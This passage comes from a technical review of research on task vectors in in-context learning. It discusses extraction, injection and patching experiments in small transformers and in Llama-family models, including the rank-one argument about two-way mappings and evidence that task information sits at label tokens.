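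More demonstrations don't always help either. The encoding tends to be clearest just before the in-context error stops falling, and then it disperses. With seven inputs and four to six layers, it peaks at around the fourth demonstration and later becomes undetectable, so an experiment with 60 demonstrations would miss it. Four demonstrations can't determine seven weights, but they may be enough to identify the Gaussian the weights came from. The extractor may be detecting this coarser information, which the model stops storing in one place once it can solve for the weights.

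When the vector is computed from a single prompt, injection in the three-layer model scores no better than guessing. Performance improves steadily as the number of prompts rises from 1 to 50. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the tasks can be, since a noisy vector won't separate two almost identical linear functions.

The model predicts well from one prompt, so the vector built from 50 prompts is less noisy than the single states the model uses in an ordinary run. In one second-layer head, each input attends mainly to the previous output, and each output attends to itself and the previous output, as if the model were updating a running summary. Yet copying the last output's state from one prompt was not enough for good predictions. Either other heads collect further information from elsewhere in the prompt, or the state works less well at $z$ than at the token it came from.

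The best layer also changes with the task. It is usually the second of three layers for linear functions, the third of six for the sine and the fifth for the token task. Always using the middle layer would suit the sine task but could miss the encoding on the token task.

### Forcing the task into a chosen layer

When an extractor finds nothing, the usual question is whether there was nothing to find. A positive control helps to answer it, by applying the same procedure to a model that is known to contain an encoding. Yang and colleagues produce such a model by adding the injection test to the training loss. After each demonstration $i$, the model minimises

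$$\ell\big(M(P_i), f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{l}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the next query in the prompt $P_i$. The second is the error when the hidden state $h_i^l$ at a chosen layer $l$ is injected into a prompt with only a new input. The gradient passes through the injected state, so training shapes both the layers that produce it and the layers that use it.

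The experiments tested eight-layer models on all three tasks, with the vector at layer 1, 3, 5 or 7. After ordinary training, injection did barely better than guessing. With the extra loss, it came close to in-context performance when the vector was at a middle or later layer. Layer 1 is probably too early for the model to have inferred the function. Models trained with and without the extra loss predict about equally well from demonstrations, so ordinary performance doesn't show which ones contain an extractable vector.

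The control shows that an eight-layer model can receive a task through the symbol at the start of the prompt, and that 50 prompts are enough to read the task out. This rules out some simple explanations for the failure in deep models. A three-layer model with the extra loss needs only five prompts to match in-context performance, whereas the ordinary model still falls slightly short with 50.

But the control is an easy case because the training objective is the same as the test, so the later layers were trained to read exactly the kind of vector that the experimenter injects. The result doesn't show that replacement would also detect a weaker encoding, or one that spans several layers. Gradually reducing the weight of the second term would show how strong an encoding must be before each method detects it. Running PCA and learned mixing on the same models would also be useful, because if either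 method found nothing, the failure couldn't be explained by the absence of an encoding.

Models trained with the extra loss also perform much better on the token task when the rule changes partway through the prompt, but worse on linear functions when the weights are three times their usual size. The control therefore differs from the ordinary model by more than an added vector.

In two further experiments, the researchers trained models on sequences from hidden Markov models and from finite automata, with a dash or a ">" before the token to be predicted, and applied the extra loss at that symbol. The task vector from a single prompt worked better in these models than in ordinary ones. A separator can therefore hold a task if training encourages it, which suggests that the small regression models didn't use theirs this way because their training didn't encourage it. With the hidden Markov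 models, part of the success may have come from the text before the first dash, which already contains some information about the task.

### Swapping the evidence for one task with another's

Forcing a model to form an encoding doesn't show how one forms without that intervention. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the whole computation in a transformer small enough to make this possible. It has two layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward network. The model predicts the next state in sequences that each come from one of $K$ Markov chains, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, which stays fixed throughout training. The task is the chain that produced the sequence.

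For this problem the ideal prediction is known. A predictor that has memorised all the tables should use

$$\hat\pi(\tau \mid \mu, S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid S)\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$$

$T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ is chain $k$'s probability of moving from the current state $\mu$ to $\tau$. $P(k \mid S)$ is the posterior probability that the sequence $S$ came from chain $k$, given the transitions seen so far. A second ideal predictor doesn't know the tables and estimates the transition probabilities by counting which states have followed $\mu$ in this sequence. Gibson and colleagues also define a simpler version of each predictor that uses only how often each state occurs, and they compare the model's output with all four.

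When the model follows the memorising predictor, its circuit works as follows:

1. The first attention layer brings each state's predecessor to it, and the first feed-forward network turns the pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

3. The second feed-forward network combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state and produces the prediction.

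The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. It can distinguish two chains with the same state frequencies but different transitions only because $\lambda$ is nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were a sum $u(s_{i-1}) + v(s_i)$, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. Unlike Yang and colleagues' regression model, this model averages within a single sequence, so the experimenter doesn't need to average over 50 sequences.

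To test the circuit, the researchers took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on sequence A, and stored the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the model on sequence B, replacing that layer's output with the stored one. If $\varphi$ carries the task, the patched model should combine A's posterior with B's current state, and the formula above gives the exact distribution to expect. They scored the match as $\exp(-D/D_{\text{uniform}})$, where $D$ is the divergence between the ideal prediction and the model's, and $D_{\text{uniform}}$ is the divergence between the ideal prediction and a uniform guess.

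The patched model behaved like this hybrid predictor in both directions. A similar swap at the first attention layer worked for models that identify the chain from state frequencies alone.

This is stronger evidence than the conflict experiments on language models, where the injected state might have changed what later attention heads read from the demonstrations. In this experiment, no attention layer comes after the patch, so nothing else can bring in evidence from the rest of sequence B. The patch also leaves the current state in place, because it overwrites only one term of the running sum. The result is compared with a whole predicted distribution, which a vector that only favoured A's most common states would not reproduce.

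The swap doesn't show whether $\varphi$ encodes the posterior over chains or a compressed table of the transitions from which the last network works out the chain. Each would contain a good deal of information about the other, so a decoder's raw score can't distinguish them. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained reference vectors for each purpose and measured how well each kind could be used for the other. Relative to these references, the model's vectors were never especially informative about the transitions, but they were informative about the identity of the chain as long as the number of chains was small enough for the model's width. The vector thus seems to identify the chain, with the transition probabilities stored in the weights.

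When trained on more chains, the model can predict without such a vector. Above about 94 chains, its second attention layer first becomes an induction head, which reads what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This lets the model predict almost optimally even for chains outside the training set. Given this circuit, copying that layer's output from another sequence should transfer only the statistics for one current state, not the whole chain. Failure to transfer the whole chain therefore wouldn't show that the model hadn't adapted to the task.

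Whether a task vector exists also depends on the stage of training. When trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the model uses the induction head for a while and then gradually switches to memorising. Near the lower threshold, the random starting weights also matter. Of 64 models trained on the same 94 chains, some soon formed an induction head, while others had not formed one within 50,000 training steps.

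Good performance on new chains also doesn't prove that an induction head is responsible. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to average evenly, the model could still learn to generalise if its hidden state had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible transition. Because the model can't single out individual examples in this setup, it has to pass the transition statistics through the averaged vector. Yang and colleagues' attention windows similarly lead the model to summarise the examples by preventing it from attending back to them individually.

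### Task vectors and the posterior over tasks

Yan and colleagues make a similar comparison with ideal inference, but look at whole hidden states instead of one attention layer. Their main experiments use three tasks at a time: three biased dice, three linear functions or three Markov chains. They estimate each task's vector $\theta_k$ by averaging the hidden state late in the sequence over 1,024 sequences from that task, then subtracting the average over all tasks. At earlier positions $t$, where the model has seen less evidence, they expect

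$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the overall mean and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative, sum to one, and should match the posterior probability of each task.

Suppose that three dice show a six with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that the model sees only sixes.

| Sixes seen | Posterior over the dice | Task part of the state |
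|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 $\theta_1$ |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.5 $\theta_1$ |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 $\theta_1$ |

The last column is simple because the three vectors sum to zero. If a language model behaved the same way, a vector from a prompt with few demonstrations would be a shortened version of the full task vector. Averaging over many short prompts would not lengthen it, because averaging removes noise but not the model's uncertainty about the task. A larger injection strength could make up for the shorter vector in this example, but not if the remaining probability favoured one of the other dice, because the vector would then point partly towards that die.

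The measured weights follow the true posterior closely in all three experiments, and the formula explains nearly all the variation in most layers. It fits poorly in the late layers of the Markov model, explaining only 60 and 52 percent of the variation in the last two. This is because the formula, like subtraction, assumes that task and token contribute separately to the state. Yan and colleagues measured how far this assumption fails by calculating how much of the variation explained by task and token comes from an interaction between them.

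| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

With dice, the last roll doesn't affect the next, so the model never has to combine it with the task. In a Markov chain, the prediction depends on both the task and the last state, and the later layers have to combine them. In-context tasks such as naming capitals also require the model to combine the task with the query. The result supports subtracting and adding vectors in early or middle layers, before the model has applied the task to the query.

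To test the vectors' effect, the researchers replaced the task part of the state with a mixture $\sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k$ with randomly drawn weights. If the vectors control the prediction, the model's output should match the prediction of someone who assigns those weights to the possible tasks. The intervention reduced the divergence from that prediction from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For linear functions, it reduced the typical error from 2.8 to 1.1. The match is good but not exact, since about a quarter of the original divergence remained in the first two cases and almost 40 percent of the error in the third.

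These vectors describe only the tasks used to define them. In other experiments, Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90 percent of the data, and up to 1,024 rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models became better at inferring tasks they had never seen. The hidden states for these new tasks moved out of the space spanned by the three common task vectors until they were nearly orthogonal to it.

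Two directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular anyway, so the angle alone is weak evidence. The researchers searched for a small set of directions, outside the span of the task vectors, whose removal most harms performance on rare tasks. Removing them eliminated 85 to 99.6 percent of what context contributes on new tasks, but at most 4 percent on the common ones. Removing random directions eliminated about 3 percent or less on new tasks. The important directions encode statistics of the context, such as how often each side of the die has come up.

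A search for new tasks among mixtures of the three common vectors would have found almost nothing, even though the model inferred those tasks well. Finding the other encoding took an optimised search on separate data. This is a reason to use learned methods as well as averages. A search that optimises for damage can also find directions that matter for reasons unrelated to the task, but the small effect on common tasks makes that less likely here.

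### How much carries over to language models

Some results do not transfer between small models and language models. Yang and colleagues found no task encoding at a separator between input and output in their small models, whereas Hendel and colleagues found one there in language models. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since language models learn what an arrow means from ordinary text, while their small models were given inputs and outputs in fixed positions and so required no separator. The trend with depth in small models also does not continue in larger ones. For linear functions of six inputs, no single layer yields a usable vector in models with five or six layers, but Hendel and colleagues extracted usable vectors from language models with 28 to 60 layers. A vector from one prompt fails in the small regression model, while separate prompts in LLaMA 7B give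 vectors that cluster by task.

The kind of task probably explains much of this. The weights of a linear function vary continuously, and a few demonstrations can be enough to compute them. A language model that sees "Apple → Red" has to recognise a relation it already knows, which is closer to identifying one of 128 memorised chains. Gibson and colleagues' vector is therefore probably a better guide to word tasks than the regression results. They suggest that large models work similarly, with early layers collecting evidence, middle layers pooling it and later layers applying the result to the query. But they tested this only in two layers, and they note that nobody has yet found the corresponding circuit in a large language model.

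Yan and colleagues looked for their geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks. As demonstrations accumulated, the hidden states moved towards the right task's vector. When the researchers changed the words or answers in an unnatural way, the states stayed almost perpendicular to the known task vectors. The pattern was strongest in the middle layers, though Gemma-3-4B was an exception.

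In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This rise is consistent with a posterior, but nobody can calculate the true posterior for such a prompt to check the weight against it. A state that drifted towards the average of similar texts could produce the same curve. A better test would be to mix the personas' vectors in chosen proportions, as in the interventions on dice and Markov chains, but Yan and colleagues leave this to future work.

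The small models that learn a task but yield no vector are still useful as counterexamples, even if they don't resemble large models. To run the positive control in a language model, a researcher could fine-tune the model with the injection loss on a few tasks, check that each extractor finds the vectors for those tasks, and then test the same extractors on tasks left out of the fine-tuning.

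## Two-way mappings and the limit of a single vector

Theoretical work on simplified transformers also predicts that a single task vector in a language model should fail on mappings that run in both directions. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector acts as one demonstration, which is a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the original prompt. They call this the linear combination conjecture. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they word it more loosely, as a single demonstration "distilled" from the originals.

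### A weighted sum at the arrow

The conjecture comes from a transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Each prompt has a task $y = Wx$ with a new random matrix $W$, which the model has to infer from the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. According to earlier analyses, the best single layer of this kind estimates the matrix as

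$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and answers a query $x$ with $W'x$. Each demonstration then contributes its output $y_i$ in proportion to $x_i \cdot x$, the match between its input and the query.

Dong and colleagues give inputs and outputs separate tokens, with an empty token between them to represent the arrow. They prove that the training loss has critical points, where its gradient vanishes, at which the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum into the state of each arrow:

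$$z = \Big(\alpha_1 \sum_i \beta_i x_i,\;\; \alpha_2 \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are the same for inputs and outputs, so the arrow's state has the form of a demonstration with a blended input and a blended output. The proof covers only models whose weight matrices have a prescribed structure, which training is not guaranteed to produce. But when the researchers trained such models, the learned matrices had a very similar structure.

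The arrow states don't improve this model's predictions, and it does equally well on prompts without arrows. They become useful when training deletes tokens at random, because they then provide a backup of the demonstrations.

### Why a swap needs more than one demonstration

After injection into a prompt with only a query, the model has a single demonstration, with input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. Its estimate of the task is therefore $W' = \bar y\, \bar x^\top$. A matrix of the form $W = uv^\top$ has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along one direction:

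$$Wx = u\,(v \cdot x)$$

Suppose this matrix has to swap two words, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice returns $x$ but also multiplies it by $c^2$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

Let $x = (1, 0)$ stand for "a" and $y = (0, 1)$ for "A". The matrix that swaps them is

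$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = y x^\top + x y^\top$$

It has rank two, and the model can build it from two separate demonstrations but not from one blend of them.

| What the model has | Estimated matrix | Output for "a" | Output for "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → A | $yx^\top$ | (0, 1), which is "A" | (0, 0), no answer |
| a → A and A → a | $yx^\top + xy^\top$ | (0, 1), which is "A" | (1, 0), which is "a" |
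| An equal blend of the two | $\tfrac14 (x+y)(x+y)^\top$ | (¼, ¼), a tie | (¼, ¼), a tie |

If the blend has unequal weights, the model outputs the same character for both queries. Whether the weights are equal or not, it should find the right letter of the alphabet but get its case right only about half the time.

### The test on Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction with "bijection tasks", which combine a mapping with its inverse. For example, the right answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". Each query has only one right answer, unlike those in the mixed prompts of Xiong, Cai and colleagues. Dong and colleagues used the replacement procedure to extract vectors from prompts with ten demonstrations, then injected the vectors into zero-shot prompts. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with demonstrations and then with the vector.

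| Task | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) | Both directions mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English and Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present and past | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
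| Present and past perfect | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

On average, the vector keeps 92 percent of the in-context accuracy when the task runs in one direction, but only 61 percent when both directions are mixed. These scores come from the best layer for each task, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the drop.

The result for upper and lower case is the most convincing. The model makes no mistakes when given demonstrations, but with the vector it produces the right letter without reliably getting the case right, as expected from the blended example.

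The other rows are harder to interpret because accuracy with the demonstrations themselves also drops. For present and past tense, in-context accuracy is 98 and 99 percent when each direction is tested separately, but 52 percent when the two are mixed. A model that always applied the same direction correctly would score about as well, so Llama-7B may never have inferred the two-way task from these prompts. If so, no method could have extracted a representation of that task from its activations.

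The paper describes the vector's scores as close to random guessing between the two directions, which would score 50 percent. Six of the eight scores are lower, so some of the wrong answers cannot result from applying a single direction perfectly.

The vector works much better on two other tasks that also map in both directions. With it, the model scores 98 percent on copying a letter and 73 percent on antonyms, compared with 100 and 83 percent with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues explain these results by treating the tasks as the two exceptions in the proof, with copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

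### How closely a vector resembles one demonstration

Dong and colleagues tested whether language models build the vector as the simplified model does by measuring which connections between tokens matter most. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. At layer 10, each demonstration's output drew mainly on its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. Injection worked best one layer later, at layer 13.

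They also changed one demonstration at a time and measured how much the extracted vector moved. Later demonstrations had more influence, which matches the weights their theory predicts when tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Both observations fit a weighted sum, but they would also fit any other model that collects information from the demonstrations and favours recent ones. They are therefore weak evidence that the vector acts as a demonstration.

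The theory could also explain why the logit lens often decodes task vectors into possible answers, since half of the blended state is a sum of the demonstrations' outputs. It doesn't explain why the lens sometimes decodes them into words that describe the rule, such as "translate".

The same paper's results for Llama-13B allow a more direct comparison. If a vector acts as one demonstration, it should help a query with no demonstrations about as much as one real demonstration would.

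| Kind of task | Vector on the bare query (%) | 1 demonstration (%) | 2 demonstrations (%) | 4 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Algorithmic | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Linguistic | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 88.9 |
| Two-way | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 67.2 |

The vector does about as well as one demonstration on factual knowledge, a little better than one on two-way tasks, and better than two on linguistic tasks. A blend of ten demonstrations might be more representative than one random example, which would explain some of this advantage. But a single demonstration also leaves the task ambiguous, and a vector that only identified the task would remove that ambiguity without resembling a demonstration.

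### Injecting several vectors

If each vector acts as one demonstration, injecting several should overcome the limit on rank. Dong and colleagues tried this on prompts that also contained one to four real demonstrations. For a prompt with $N$ demonstrations, they extracted $N+1$ vectors from separate ten-demonstration prompts and replaced the states of all $N+1$ arrows with them. The table gives the results on two-way tasks.

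| Demonstrations in the prompt | Llama-13B: none / one / all arrows replaced (%) | Pythia-12B: none / one / all arrows replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 / 60.4 / 61.8 | 41.9 / 53.1 / 53.9 |
| 2 | 56.5 / 62.4 / 64.5 | 50.8 / 58.7 / 59.2 |
| 3 | 62.2 / 66.5 / 68.1 | 55.7 / 58.8 / 59.6 |
| 4 | 67.2 / 70.4 / 72.5 | 57.9 / 59.4 / 60.3 |

Replacing every arrow was better than replacing only the last one in all eight comparisons, but by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Most of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On translation in Llama-13B, the extra vectors slightly reduced accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

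Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the last arrow's dominant role. They note that only this arrow can attend to the whole prompt, and cite Hendel and colleagues' conflict experiment.

Another possible reason is that the vectors were too similar. They all came from prompts that mixed both directions, so they should all be roughly the same blend, and adding nearly identical rank-one matrices gives a matrix that is still close to rank one. In the example with "a" and "A", suppose that one vector weights the two directions 0.8 to 0.2 and another weights them 0.2 to 0.8. Their matrices add up to

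$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0.68 \\ 0.68 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

which favours the right answer for both queries. A better test would therefore combine one vector from lower-to-upper prompts with another from upper-to-lower prompts. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, conclude from a large study that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. A two-way mapping could be one of these tasks, with each direction as a subtask.

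### Whether rank explains the failure

Taken literally, the rank-one argument also rules out tasks on which the vectors succeed. A matrix $uv^\top$ maps every query to a multiple of $u$, so it can't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the vectors for Paris and Tokyo are parallel. It can't copy 26 different letters either, because the exception $y = x$ covers only one letter and a matrix that leaves a whole alphabet unchanged generally needs a much higher rank. Since the vector scores 98 percent on copying, Llama-7B can't be using it as a rank-one map from queries to answers.

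When Dong and colleagues reproduced task vectors in linear transformers, injecting a task vector worked about as well as giving one demonstration, as the conjecture predicts. But they tested injection only on tasks whose matrix $W$ has rank one, so the experiment doesn't show how a single vector could support the richer mappings that language models perform.

The random matrix in the regression task exists only in the prompt, so the vector has to contain it. A language model's weights already contain capitals and translations, and the vector may only have to select among them, as in Gibson and colleagues' small model of memorised Markov chains. Rank doesn't limit a vector that works as a switch. Suppose that a hidden state is $(a, b, t)$ and that a later layer computes

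$$(1 - t)\,(a, b) + t\,(b, a)$$

Injecting a single vector that sets $t$ to 1 makes this layer swap $a$ and $b$, whatever their values. The swap has rank two, but the layer's weights implement it, and the vector only turns it on. The layer must multiply $t$ by $a$ and $b$, which a nonlinear layer can do at least approximately.

Antonyms suggest that something like this happens in practice. Todd and colleagues point out that adding a fixed offset to word vectors cannot map each word to its antonym. The same offset $v$ would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big", so $2v = 0$. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) proves this more generally for relations that return to their starting point after a fixed number of steps, such as the seven days of the week. Yet a single function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions, so the layers after the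 injection must do more than pass on a fixed offset.

The explanation that antonyms satisfy $y = -x$ is doubtful. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature, so their hidden states probably have much in common. Even if every pair were exact opposites, reversing many different pairs would again require a high rank. More plausibly, the model has learned "opposite of" as one relation that works in either direction. Translating in both directions, however, requires the model to recognise the query's language and choose between two relations.

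The extraction query could cause the same failure without any limit on rank. The vector comes from the last arrow, which follows an upper-case or lower-case query. By the extraction layer, the activation there may already encode the direction that this query requires, so the vector from a prompt ending in "D →" could encode "convert to lower case" rather than "swap the case". It would then work on upper-case test queries and fail on lower-case ones. If extraction and test queries are each upper case half the time, independently of each other, accuracy would be about 50 percent. If the vector encodes a direction, accuracy should be much higher when the two queries have the same case than when they have opposite cases, whereas a blended demonstration gives no reason for a difference. Reporting accuracy separately for these two groups would therefore reveal whether the extraction query is responsible.

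### Evidence from function vectors and trained vectors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether a function vector is a weighted sum of contributions from single demonstrations. They used prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations and computed a function vector for each prompt. They then blocked the last token's attention to all but one demonstration and the query, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration, and fitted

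$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity between the fitted and the real vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5 percent of the variation. Injecting the fitted sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

This supports the conjecture's claim about how the vector forms. Part of the result is expected, because an attention head's output is always a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. It is more surprising that one set of weights fits many prompts.

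The weights can still depend on what the demonstrations contain, whereas in the linear model they depend only on position. When two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous, for example fitting both copying a character and changing it, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference grew when demonstrations could attend to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' results also don't show that the sum acts as one demonstration after injection, since a sum of vectors can equally well work as a switch.

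A constant vector is most limited at the end of the model, where no layers remain to combine it with the query. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, replacing the fitted matrix with a constant vector at that point reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 55.7 percent. This is a reason to expect failures from vectors that act late, but it doesn't establish a limit for vectors injected in the middle layers.

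The vectors trained by Yang, Cho and colleagues could help to distinguish a limit of single vectors from a failure of extraction. Their linear description of a vector's effect on film reviews assumes that the vector makes the same change to the final state for every review. A vector that made the same change for every letter couldn't swap the letters' case, because swapping requires a change that depends on the query. But they fitted this description only to sentiment classification, and their trained vectors also did well on tasks that included antonyms.

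None of their tasks mixes a mapping with its inverse. Training a vector to swap upper and lower case would be a simple extension, since Llama-7B already swaps case perfectly when given demonstrations. If one trained vector scored close to 100 percent on held-out letters, the extracted vector's 55 percent would reflect a limit of extraction rather than of single vectors.

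## Tasks encoded across several tokens

Most of the methods so far extract the task from one token, usually the last one before the answer. This works only if the model has gathered the task information from the demonstrations at that token, in a form that doesn't depend on the query. A model can instead leave the information at the demonstrations and retrieve the relevant part when it processes the query. A vector from the last token would then fail even if a single vector could in principle encode the task. This failure would have a different cause from the limit that *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* predicts for two-way mappings.

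### Information left at the label words

A simple model of one attention head shows how this can happen. Suppose that the head serves the last token and attends only to the labels of the demonstrations. Let $v_i$ be what it reads at label $i$, and let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the weight it gives that label when the query is $x$. Its output is

$$o(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i(x) = 1$$

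If the task is to name capitals, every label's state may contain much the same information, roughly "capital of the country just before". In that case, all the $v_i$ equal some $v$, so $o(x) = v$ for every query, and a vector extracted with a dummy query works for any other query.

Now suppose the demonstrations are "red circle → A, red square → A, blue circle → B, blue square → B". No single demonstration shows that colour determines the label, and each label's state may contain only its own case, such as "red circle goes with A". The model can still label a red triangle correctly by giving most weight to the labels that follow red shapes. But if the dummy query is a blue triangle, the head's output will mostly encode B, and the extracted vector will push the model towards B on every later query. On a balanced set of queries, that would be no better than guessing. Averaging over many dummy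 queries would give an even mixture of A and B, which is no more useful.

LLaMA shows a similar difference between tasks. On a knowledge task, injecting a vector from the last position gave about the same accuracy as providing demonstrations. Researchers found no such vector for a categorisation task whose rule becomes clear only from several demonstrations. In both tasks, the state at each label first formed a local task vector tied to that label's demonstration. In later layers, these local vectors converged in the knowledge task but stayed separate in the categorisation task.

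On the knowledge task, accuracy fell only when the researchers erased all the label states, as one would expect if each label held a copy of the same information. On the categorisation task, accuracy fell gradually as they erased more labels, so each label probably held a different piece of the evidence.

The alternative to a last-token vector is to patch the labels themselves:

1. Run the model on the real demonstrations and record the state of each label token at one or more layers.
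2. Build a second prompt with the same layout, in which dummy demonstrations that don't reveal the task come before the new query.
3. At the same layers, overwrite each dummy label's state with the recorded one, and leave the last token alone.
4. Let the model finish and read off its answer.

This restores the $v_i$ and lets the model compute new weights for the new query. The recorded states can't contain information about the query, because the labels come before it. But each label's state must also encode its input, since the dummies have replaced the real inputs. The two prompts must also line up token by token, which takes some care because a tokenizer can split words of the same length into different numbers of tokens.

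Before these experiments, *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that label words collect information from the demonstrations in early layers and supply it to the final prediction in later layers. Yang and colleagues also found the task encoded at the output tokens in small models trained on linear functions, under one prompt format.

### Replacing all the labels at once

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt. They averaged the states from ten prompts for one task, patched them into a prompt that demonstrated another, and counted how often the model switched to the first task. A classifier could identify the task at the last token of the demonstrations with 100 percent accuracy, but replacing that token's state never made the model switch at any of the 28 layers. When they replaced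 the states of all the labels at layer 8, in 94 percent of cases the model wrote a word in upper case instead of repeating it. Replacing only the inputs had no effect.

The failure at a single token is weak evidence about the usual task vectors, because Cheng and Zhang patched the last token of the demonstrations and the first token of the query, whereas Hendel and colleagues patched the last token before the answer. The prompt also still contained intact demonstrations of the other task. Setting the last demonstration token's state to zero left accuracy at 100 percent, so the model could evidently get the task from elsewhere. When patching a few labels fails in such a prompt, the remaining labels may be outweighing the patched ones, which using dummy demonstrations would prevent.

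Patching all the labels also worked for only a few pairs of tasks. The average success over 56 pairs was 16.7 percent, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the labels encode templates for the output format, because success depended heavily on format. For example, when they patched states from ordinary upper-case prompts into prompts that required upper case with a full stop, the model never gave the answer without the full stop. This result fits their conclusion poorly, since a transferred template should have removed the full stop.

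In a control with 20 queries, the switch from repeating to upper case succeeded 95 percent of the time when each state was in its proper position and 55 percent of the time when the positions were shuffled. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on which label receives which state, as expected if the labels held similar copies.

### Which tokens the answer draws on

Patching tests what a state can make the model do. A complementary test leaves the states unchanged but stops the query and the answer prompt from attending to some of them. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to text classification with four demonstrations. It divided the demonstration tokens, excluding labels, into template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (including punctuation) and content words.

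Let $\mathrm{Acc}(H)$ be the accuracy when the test example can attend only to the states in $H$, and let $H_P$ be all the states in the prompt. A group $H^*$ is performance-critical if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(H^*) \gg \mathrm{Acc}(\varnothing) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(H_P) \gg \mathrm{Acc}(H_P \setminus H^*)$$

The first condition requires the group to help by itself, and the second requires accuracy to fall without it. The table gives averages over six datasets, with the labels left visible in every row except the first.

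| Demonstration tokens visible to the test example | Llama 2 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 33B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 36.0 | 59.5 | 54.6 |
| Content | 37.9 | 49.5 | 47.9 |
| Stopwords | 59.4 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Template | 67.3 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Content and stopwords | 37.9 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| Template and stopwords | 67.0 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| All | 70.7 | 80.2 | 81.6 |

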